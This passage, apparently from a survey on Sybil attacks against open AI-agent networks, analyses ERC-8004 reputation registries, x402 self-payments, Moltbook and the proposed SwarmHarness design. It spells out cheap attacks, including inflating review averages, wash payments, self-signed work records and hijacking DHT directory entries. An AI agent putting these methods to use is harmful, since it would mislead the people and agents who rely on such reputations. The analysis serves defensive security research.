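Most of the defences described so far exist as proofs, simulations or prototypes. Several open networks run without them, and some publish enough data for outsiders to study who joins and who praises whom. The most detailed measurements cover ERC-8004, a standard for open agent registries that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. This is the standard that prompted Zhang and colleagues to design AgentValve.

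### The ERC-8004 registries

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every record up to 13 May 2026 from the registries on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that points to a registration file, where the owner describes the agent and lists its services. The owner can sell the token, and the agent's reviews stay with its number.

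The reputation registry stores reviews, each a number with optional labels such as "uptime". Anyone with a wallet (a blockchain account) can review an agent by paying a transaction fee, except the agent's owner and those the owner has authorised to manage it. But creating another wallet is free, so an owner can use a second one to review their own agent. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet in use.

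An earlier draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, required reviewers to have signed permission from the agent they rated. It warned that Sybil attacks would still be possible, and an owner could give permission to its own false reviewers. The rule would have stopped strangers from ruining an agent's score, but the agent could also have silenced unhappy customers by withholding permission.

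| Blockchain | Registered agents | Valid file that lists a service | Rated agents | Reviewers | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 1,559 | 618 | 3,058 |
| BSC | 90,145 | 4% | 4,310 | 76 | 29,444 |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 28,592 | 3,073 | 122,798 |

Xiong and colleagues call the listed services "live" in their abstract, but their count includes any service that a valid file declares, so the number that work may be lower. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no registration file.

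Ownership records don't reliably show how many operators there are. On Base, the top 1% of wallets owned 54.9% of the agents, but some large holders were platforms that register agents for other people. One of them, Nookplot, received 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 on to different addresses. Ownership looked much more even on BSC, but 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC, shared essentially the same one-line description of a trading agent. They could belong to thousands of customers of one service, or to one operator with thousands of wallets.

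### The price of a reputation

The registry averages the reviews from whichever wallets the reader selects, and the standard contains a warning against selecting all of them. But an agent dealing with an unfamiliar agent seldom has a basis for deciding which reviewers to trust, and the services that were supposed to rate reviewers don't exist yet.

A reader who does include everyone is easy to mislead, because the registry accepts numbers up to 10³⁸. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target t with one review of

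(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews that averaged 99.9. One review of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Limiting review scores to between 0 and 100 would not add much to the cost of inflating an agent's average. Suppose an agent has four honest reviews that average 50, and its owner wants an average of 90. One review of 250 is enough without the limit, while with it the owner needs 16 reviews of 100, which cost about 4 cents on Base.

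Xiong and colleagues treated an average review score of 90 as the threshold for trust. They calculated that the median cost of moving an agent's average across it was the fee for a single review, which was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack.

Even honest reviews don't produce a meaningful average, because reviewers use different scales. On Base, for example, 730 of the 764 values above 100 recorded an agent's revenue.

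Few reviews come with evidence that the reviewer used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 95% of reviews referred to neither a payment nor a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of transfer that x402 payments use, though they might have paid in another way or tried a free service. Reviews of 11,800 other agents on Base are harder to explain, because those agents had no registration file and the registry therefore listed no service for reviewers to try.

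### How the study identified false reviewers

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, and the public record shows who sent it first. Xiong and colleagues used this to group reviewers. If wallet A was the first to fund B, and B was the first to fund C, they put B and C in the same group. They also merged groups from different blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers in both groups. This method flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BSC and 90.6% on Base.

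Some of those reviewers are probably independent, because two strangers who buy currency from the same exchange can have the same first funder. Companies that manage wallets for customers' agents also tend to fund them all from one account. For these reasons, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of x402 payments, excluded exchanges from its groups and did not treat shared funding as proof of a single operator. Xiong and colleagues describe no such exclusion. However, excluding exchanges would also let an attacker avoid detection by funding each wallet from one.

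The method also misses attackers who use a smart contract (a program on the blockchain) to fund their wallets, because it ignores wallets first funded that way. Xiong and colleagues found one operator on Base that had funded 80 reviewers like this. Each reviewer gave ten agents a perfect score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

The reviewers' behaviour supports some of the flags. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all reviews on that blockchain. Nearly three-quarters of the group's reviews gave a score of exactly 70. A single program almost certainly wrote the group's reviews, but it could be a clumsy rating service rather than an attack. The flagged percentages are therefore better read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt than as the share who cheated.

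### What remains without the flagged reviews

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents that keep at least one review | 1,312 (84.2%) | 954 (22.1%) | 3,770 (13.2%) |

Across the three blockchains, about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents keep any feedback. In a second set of results in the paper, the shares are 84.5%, 27.7% and 10.6%.

On Ethereum, the flagged reviews mostly helped the agents they rated. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged ones raised the score by a median of 11 points, and by 15.9 points for agents with a valid file and a listed service, which customers are most likely to choose. On BSC, the flagged reviews lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points. On Base, almost every kind of agent received flagged reviews, including those with no file. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether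 anyone lost money as a result of the flagged reviews.

Most agents have no reputation to manipulate. In a separate count on Ethereum up to 9 June, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of agents had never received a review, and that agents rarely reviewed one another. Much of what agents do is not recorded on a blockchain, so the count may understate how much they deal with each other.

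### Proposed changes to ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a test for whether an agent is active, so that directories can hide placeholders. They also recommend that each label have a fixed unit and range, and that the registry use a median or trimmed average and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

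These changes would make scores easier to compare and stop a single extreme review from deciding the result. They would not stop an attacker with many wallets, so the researchers also propose capping the combined influence of wallets that share a funder or a verified owner. A cap based on funding would treat honest customers who funded their wallets from the same exchange as one reviewer, so verified ownership is the better basis where it is available.

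Xiong and colleagues also propose making influence more expensive, for example by requiring reviewers to put down a deposit that they lose if a dispute goes against them. They want each review to refer to a real payment or a confirmed task, and the registry would have to check that reference. On Base, 770 reviews already claimed to include proof of payment, but the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for reviews without evidence. They did not build or test any of these changes.

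### Payments between an operator's own wallets

Even a genuine payment is weak evidence if the buyer and seller are the same party. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They grouped wallets by funding and by unusual patterns in their addresses, then checked whether the money left the group.

| Where the payment went | Share of payments |
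|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21.20% |
| To another wallet in a linked group | 63.78% |
| Outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.02% |

Three wallets alone paid themselves 27 million times, and all three stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. Such payments are cheap to make because the services that process x402 payments usually cover the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all payments in the record came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each.

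The middle row of the table isn't proof of manipulation, because a company that manages wallets may move money between them for real customers. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for the genuine market, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached a named service from outside its group. A review system that accepted any x402 payment as proof of a customer could count most of this internal traffic as coming from customers. Ramji and colleagues designed Anduin to resist such payments.

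### Trust links on the Pilot Protocol

The Pilot Protocol is a network that gives each agent an address and encrypted connections to others. Its agents choose their contacts instead of rating one another. By default, an agent can't receive messages from strangers. Two agents must first exchange a signed handshake through a central registry and both agree to the link.

*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) analysed a snapshot of 626 agents from 11 February 2026. The agents had 1,567 links with one another, an average of five each. The most common number of links was three and the highest was 39, counting any link an agent had to itself. The largest connected group contained 412 agents, while 66 agents had no link to any other. A measure of clustering, the tendency of two agents with a shared contact to be linked to each other, was 47 times higher than in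 a random network.

Methods such as SybilLimit, which follow links outwards from a trusted agent, would work poorly on this network. An agent in the largest group has no path to the 214 agents outside it, so it would have to reject all of them, honest or not.

Calin reports that most of the agents discovered and joined the network without human direction, and sees the links between them as a society that nobody designed. The data can't confirm this, because the registry records links, addresses and self-reported skills, but not who runs an agent or why it accepted a link. Calin acknowledges that people set up some of the agents by hand and that the records don't show which ones. Calin's company also runs the network, so the interpretation is not independent.

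Two patterns in the data suggest another explanation. Agents often trusted others with neighbouring addresses, which the registry assigns in order of arrival, and 401 agents had a trust link to themselves. Calin suggests that a setup script may have linked each agent to everyone on a list that included itself. An operator who started 30 agents with such a script would produce neighbouring addresses, self-links and a tightly connected group, but so would 30 strangers who installed the same software on the same day. The study cannot distinguish between the two because the messages are encrypted and it covers only one moment.

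### How many people were behind Moltbook?

Wiz examined Moltbook's database between 31 January and 1 February 2026 and found 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owner accounts, which may not correspond to 17,000 people. Wiz concluded that Moltbook consisted largely of "humans operating fleets of bots", but the ratio of agents to owner accounts is weak evidence for this.

An agent on Moltbook doesn't need an owner account. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human operator as optional, and the records Wiz found included a code for claiming an agent. Many of the 1.5 million agents may therefore have had no recorded owner. Later data supports this. *Form Without Function* (2026) found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to Moltbook agents, and 99.99% of those accounts had exactly one agent.

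That study concludes that no one on Moltbook operated many agents, but one person can open many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 98.8% still had the default profile picture. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that 30.9% of 18,651 owner accounts had no followers. It also found that 31% of 22,020 early agents belonged to groups of three or more with nearly identical names, such as MoltBot_1 and MoltBot_2. The largest group had 167 agents. Similar names suggest a common operator, but they could also come from popular software with a default name.

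The number of people behind Moltbook's agents therefore remains unknown. The number of accounts that were really agents is also unknown, because the platform did not check whether a program or a person wrote a post. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) identified 175,036 accounts over the first two months but could not determine which of them acted on their own.

### Would stronger entry rules have helped?

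In all these networks, an operator could create identities at little or no cost, and the public totals did not reliably show how many operators there were. Researchers had to infer which identities shared an operator from funding, names or timing, and had no set of known operators to check their methods against. Most of the data comes from the networks' first months, when developers were still testing and some users had reasons to inflate activity.

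None of the networks required a substantial deposit, a vouch from an existing member or a verified owner for every agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person at most one root credential and tying every agent to the person or organisation behind it, so that others can see when several agents share an owner. Moltbook's optional link to an X account was a weak version of this. Its failure to identify people is weak evidence about whether a network that checks official documents would also fail.

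In the ERC-8004 data, a review cost about 20 times as much on Ethereum as on Base. Base had about 90 times as many flagged reviews as Ethereum, but only five times as many unflagged ones. This fits the idea that fees discourage mass reviewing more than ordinary use. The comparison is rough, though, because Base also had more registered agents and different platforms, and BSC had fewer unflagged reviews than Ethereum despite its lower fees. To measure the effect of price, a network would have to change its own fee and compare the reviews before and after.

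## How do these defences hold up when combined in one network?

Combining several defences would make a network harder to attack if each covered a weakness in another. *SwarmHarness* (Jose, 2026) proposes combining mutual TLS with pinned keys, a puzzle at registration, trust scores that start at zero, and work records that the customer has to sign.

SwarmHarness is meant to let people share idle computers. Each machine, or node, offers skills such as summarising text. It earns credits by doing tasks for others and spends them on tasks of its own, so an agent could hire computing power without involving a person. The design has no experiments behind it, and the software is still only planned. Jose assumes that nodes are self-interested but not malicious, and lists protection against deliberately wrong results as an open problem. But Jose also claims some resistance to Sybil attacks and collusion,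 which an open network would need.

### An honest node joins

Suppose the hospital has a spare machine that can read scanned invoices.

1. On its first run, the node generates a key pair and derives its identifier from it.
2. It solves a SHA-256 puzzle to register.
3. It finds an existing member on the local network, through a short list of published domain names, or at an address its owner supplies.
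4. It publishes its public key, skills, spare capacity and trust score in a shared directory, and renews the entry regularly.
5. The insurer's agent needs an invoice read. A program called a router fetches the directory's list for that skill, scores each node and sends the task to the best one over mutual TLS.
6. The insurer's agent rates the result and signs the record. The hospital's node receives credits, and its trust score rises.

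Each credited task closes a fixed fraction, α, of the gap between the node's trust score and 1. A node that starts at zero has a score of 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ after n credited tasks. Jose gives no value for α. If α is 0.1, the score is 0.1 after one task, 0.52 after seven, and just over 0.9 after 22. There is no threshold at which a node becomes "trusted", but nodes with higher scores get more work.

The router adds up four weighted terms for each node: whether it has the skill, how idle it is, how fast it responds and its trust score. If the weights are equal and all nodes respond equally fast, an idle newcomer beats a node with a trust score of 0.9 only when that node is more than 90% busy, so the hospital may wait a long time for its first task.

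Once a node has some trust, waiting for work also lowers it, because scores decay while a node is idle. Suppose a score decays by 10% a day while idle. A node that gets one task a day then levels off at 0.53, however good its work is. An operator who can send tasks to its own nodes can keep each one above 0.9 with only nine tasks a day.

Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks using records from the forum of MakerDAO, an online organisation, and found that discounting old feedback helped the attacker, who could keep adding new identities with fresh feedback. Their discount applied to everyone's feedback, whereas Jose's applies only to idle nodes, but both favour anyone who can produce new records at will.

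### One operator joins 1,000 times

Suppose an operator creates 1,000 identities that can each both submit tasks and carry them out. At five seconds per puzzle, registering them takes 83 minutes on one processor core and costs 7 cents.

Jose gives each new node a starting grant of credits, which stays locked until the node has served one task and the customer has signed for it. This is supposed to make an attacker do at least one real task per identity. A new customer can submit one free task, and Jose limits free tasks by address range and by key.

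The limit by key does little against false identities, since each has its own key. The limit by address range is more useful. If it allowed one free task a day, an attacker with a single range could not use 1,000 new keys to get 1,000 free tasks from honest nodes.

But this attacker needs only one free task. Identity A uses it to hire identity B and signs for the result, which unlocks B's grant. B then hires other identities, which can each do the same. If a grant pays for three tasks, all 1,000 identities have unlocked theirs after seven rounds, and together they hold enough credits to buy about 3,000 tasks from honest nodes. Jose applies the limits to free tasks, not to these grants. Extending them to cover both would slow the attack considerably.

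The identities can raise every trust score above 0.9 by signing for 22,000 tasks among themselves, without doing the tasks. Each record needs two signatures, and one processor core can produce all 44,000 in a few seconds. The payments can be tiny, because the customer sets the price of each task and the price doesn't affect the increase in trust. The operator keeps the credits.

The next table shows how a router with equal weights would then score four nodes. It leaves out response speed, which is assumed to be the same for all four.

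| Node | Reported load | Trust score | Router's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established honest node | 50% | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Honest newcomer | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| False node with no record | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| False node after 22 self-signed tasks | 0% | 0.9 | 0.73 |

The false node beats every honest node in the table. An established honest node could match it only if it had no work. The attacker may not need the 22 tasks, because nodes publish their own trust scores and Jose describes no procedure for checking them, so an attacker could publish a score of 1.

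### The open directory

Mutual TLS and pinning work as intended during this attack. But the insurer's agent looked up a skill, not a particular node, so it first pins whatever key the directory lists. If 100 honest nodes offer to read invoices and the attacker adds 1,000 false entries, 91% of the list is false.

The attacker can also take over the list. SwarmHarness spreads its directory across its members in a distributed hash table (DHT). The software hashes the name of a skill and stores that skill's list on the nodes whose identifiers are closest to the result. Anyone can compute that hash and generate key pairs until enough of the resulting identifiers are close to it.

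IPFS, a file-sharing network, has a directory of the same type. *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* (2023) describes an attack that places at least 20 false nodes closer to a file's identifier than any honest node. The false nodes then receive all new entries for that file and can discard them. *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (De Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat, 2025) cites a measurement in which an ordinary eight-core desktop found 20 suitable identifiers in under 90 minutes.

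A later defence for IPFS looks for suspicious clusters of identifiers and, if it finds one, also stores the entry on honest nodes further away. De Moura Netto and colleagues evaded it by spacing out their false nodes, which then returned false entries. IPFS stops searching once it has collected ten entries, so these false entries caused about 80% of searches to fail. The researchers stopped the attack by both storing every entry on all nodes within a calculated distance, whether or not anything looked suspicious, and searching along several separate paths.

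Jose's design includes neither measure. A SwarmHarness network with 1,000 honest nodes would also be much easier to attack than IPFS. An attacker who generates about 20,000 key pairs should get 20 suitable identifiers, and has to solve puzzles only for those 20. The remedy for IPFS would keep honest nodes on the list but would not remove the false ones.

Routers are in the directory too, so the attacker can run some of them. Jose points out that a dishonest router can't change the credit records, because customers sign them. It can still send every task to the attacker's nodes.

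### Two signatures from one owner

An operator who owns both the nodes and their customers can fabricate work on a large scale without compromising either, because the second signature doesn't show that the two keys belong to different parties. Jose's argument that such fabrication would require compromising both applies only to outsiders.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, a system with the same weakness. Kroehl is affiliated with MolTrust, which has run since March 2026. Both parties sign a record of each interaction, MolTrust stores a fingerprint of the record on a blockchain, and a registry computes the trust scores. An agent therefore can't publish its own score, as it could in SwarmHarness, but one owner can still sign as both parties.

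Kroehl also proposes judging whether participants are independent by who endorses whom instead of by what they say about themselves. No group of closely linked participants could count for more than a set share of the total. A ring of 1,000 identities that endorsed only one another would count as one group. The attacker could respond by splitting the identities into small groups with few links between them.

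Self-dealing of this kind may already be common. In the ERC-8004 data for Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found that suspected false reviews affected 81% of the agents with a valid file and a listed service.

Under the signing rule, a customer that doesn't sign in time loses its priority for future tasks. Jose intends this to deter collusion, but it also punishes an honest customer that refuses to sign for bad work.

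### Trust that rises after bad work

When several nodes share a task, SwarmHarness estimates how much each one improved the result. It adds the nodes in many random orders and averages the improvement each makes when it joins, a measure called the Shapley value. It then divides the payment in proportion to the positive contributions. A node that contributed nothing gets no payment, and its trust score falls.

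If no node improved the result, the printed algorithm splits the payment equally. Its next step raises the trust of every node that received a payment. Suppose a node with a score of 0.5 returns nonsense:

| The node works | Its share of the payment | Its new trust score |
|---|---|---|
| With a node that does good work | Nothing | 0.45 |
| With another node that returns nonsense | Half | 0.55 |
| Alone | All of it | 0.55 |

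A node that works alone therefore can never lose trust through bad work, and Jose describes single-node tasks as the common case. The attacker's nodes could return nonsense to the insurer's agent and, if that agent signed, gain trust from each task.

This is easy to correct by having the algorithm pay nothing when nobody improved the result and lower the trust of everyone involved. That would protect honest customers from bad nodes, but it would not affect the 22,000 invented tasks, because the attacker's own customers would rate them all as perfect.

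The last step of the algorithm has a similar gap. It subtracts the price from the customer's balance without checking that the balance is large enough. According to the accompanying text, the system validates each task before changing any balance. But if a customer with ten credits submits two ten-credit tasks at once, both can pass validation before the customer is charged for either.

### Adding a vouching rule

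Suppose SwarmHarness required each new node to have signatures from two members, as in Laws and Nita-Rotaru's PANDA experiment. The attacker would have to persuade honest members to provide four signatures, two for each of its first two identities. At $5 per signature, that would cost $20 instead of 7 cents. Those two identities could then sign for the other 998, because PANDA doesn't limit how many newcomers a member can sign for.

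Duniter, software for running cryptocurrencies, uses a web of trust in which each member can certify only a fixed number of others, according to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025). The software also removes members who no longer meet a rule on distance within the network, and time limits slow down any attack. If each member could sign one certificate a week and newcomers needed two, an attacker starting with two identities would need about 16 weeks to reach 1,000. That gives members time to notice the attack, but honest membership starting from the same size could grow no faster.

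Someone who vouches carefully may still admit the same operator twice. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) explains that a web of trust links a key to a person but does not show that the person has no other keys. Someone can take a different key to each signing event and have different people certify each one in good faith. In SwarmHarness, in-person vouching would at least make each extra identity require a meeting instead of a few seconds of computing.

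### Scoring from each agent's own viewpoint

If the score started from the insurer's own dealings, the 22,000 invented tasks would not raise the attacker's score until the attacker did real work for someone the insurer's agent already trusts.

What one real job is worth then depends on the formula. Nasrulin and colleagues show that three common methods each have a weakness:

- With maximum flow, every identity behind the same honest link can get the same score. A link worth 5 gives 1,000 identities a score of 5 each.
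- If the score counts how often a random walk visits a node, two identities can pass the walk back and forth between them.
- If the score counts only whether the walk reaches a node, the attacker can arrange its identities in a long chain and raise the score of each one along it.

MeritRank limits all three by dividing each member's trust among those it rates and ending walks early, so all 1,000 identities share the few visits a walk makes before it stops. It also cuts the score of any node that walks reach mainly through one other node. This would also lower the score of an honest newcomer with a single customer.

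Anduin, which ranks providers by payments, has a weakness similar to that of plain maximum flow. The proof by Ramji and colleagues limits each provider's rating, but not the total for all providers. If the attacker's false buyer spends $50 at a provider the insurer uses, it can then pay each of 1,000 false providers and get that money back. With fees of 1.7 cents a payment, the attacker could give each of them a rating of up to $50 for about $67 in total. Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve avoids this because each payment reserves part of the trust on its route, so the 1,000 identities have to share the same $50.

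Combining Anduin with SwarmHarness could weaken Anduin further, because the attacker could spend the credits from the 1,000 starting grants at honest providers. To prevent this, the network would have to exclude granted credits from the ratings.

### The defences compared

The four defences in SwarmHarness together cost this attacker about 7 cents, because identities that have solved the puzzle can produce everything else the network requires. An added defence helps most when it requires evidence from someone the attacker doesn't control. The table compares the main defences, assuming, as before, that each puzzle takes five seconds on a rented core and a vouch costs $5.

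| Defence | What it proves | What 1,000 identities cost an attacker | What an honest newcomer pays | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS with a self-generated key | The other side can use this key | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Nobody has copied the key |
| Pinning | The key matches the one on record | Almost nothing | The work of delivering the first pin safely | The first key was genuine |
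| Fixed puzzle | Someone did some computing | 7 cents | 5 seconds | Each identity is worth very little |
| Ergo | Members can all solve a puzzle at the same time | 21 cents if they join slowly, up to $35 if they join at once, plus purges | About 10 seconds, or over an hour during a large attack | The attacker has at most one-eighteenth of the computing power |
| $100 refundable deposit for a week | Someone has money at stake | $4,800, with $100,000 locked up | $4.80, with $100 locked up | Others can prove misconduct |
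| $30 security key per identity | Each identity has its own device | $30,000 | $30 | Manufacturers and registrars are honest |
| Two vouches, with no limit per member | Two members signed for the newcomer | $20 | Two introductions | Every member vouches carefully |
| SybilLimit, with a million honest agents | The newcomer is well connected to honest members | About $500 | Enough links to established members | The honest network is fast mixing |
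| Countersigned work records | Two keys agree that a task took place | Almost nothing | 22 tasks to reach a score of 0.9 | Customer and worker have different owners |
| Anduin | Buyers with a provider in common have paid this one | About $67 for ratings of up to $50 each | No rating until a connected buyer pays | The attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses |
| AgentValve | Enough unused trust leads to the provider to cover the payment | $50 for $50 of trust, shared by all 1,000 | The same fee for the same trust | The founding agents are honest, and buyers report fraud in time |
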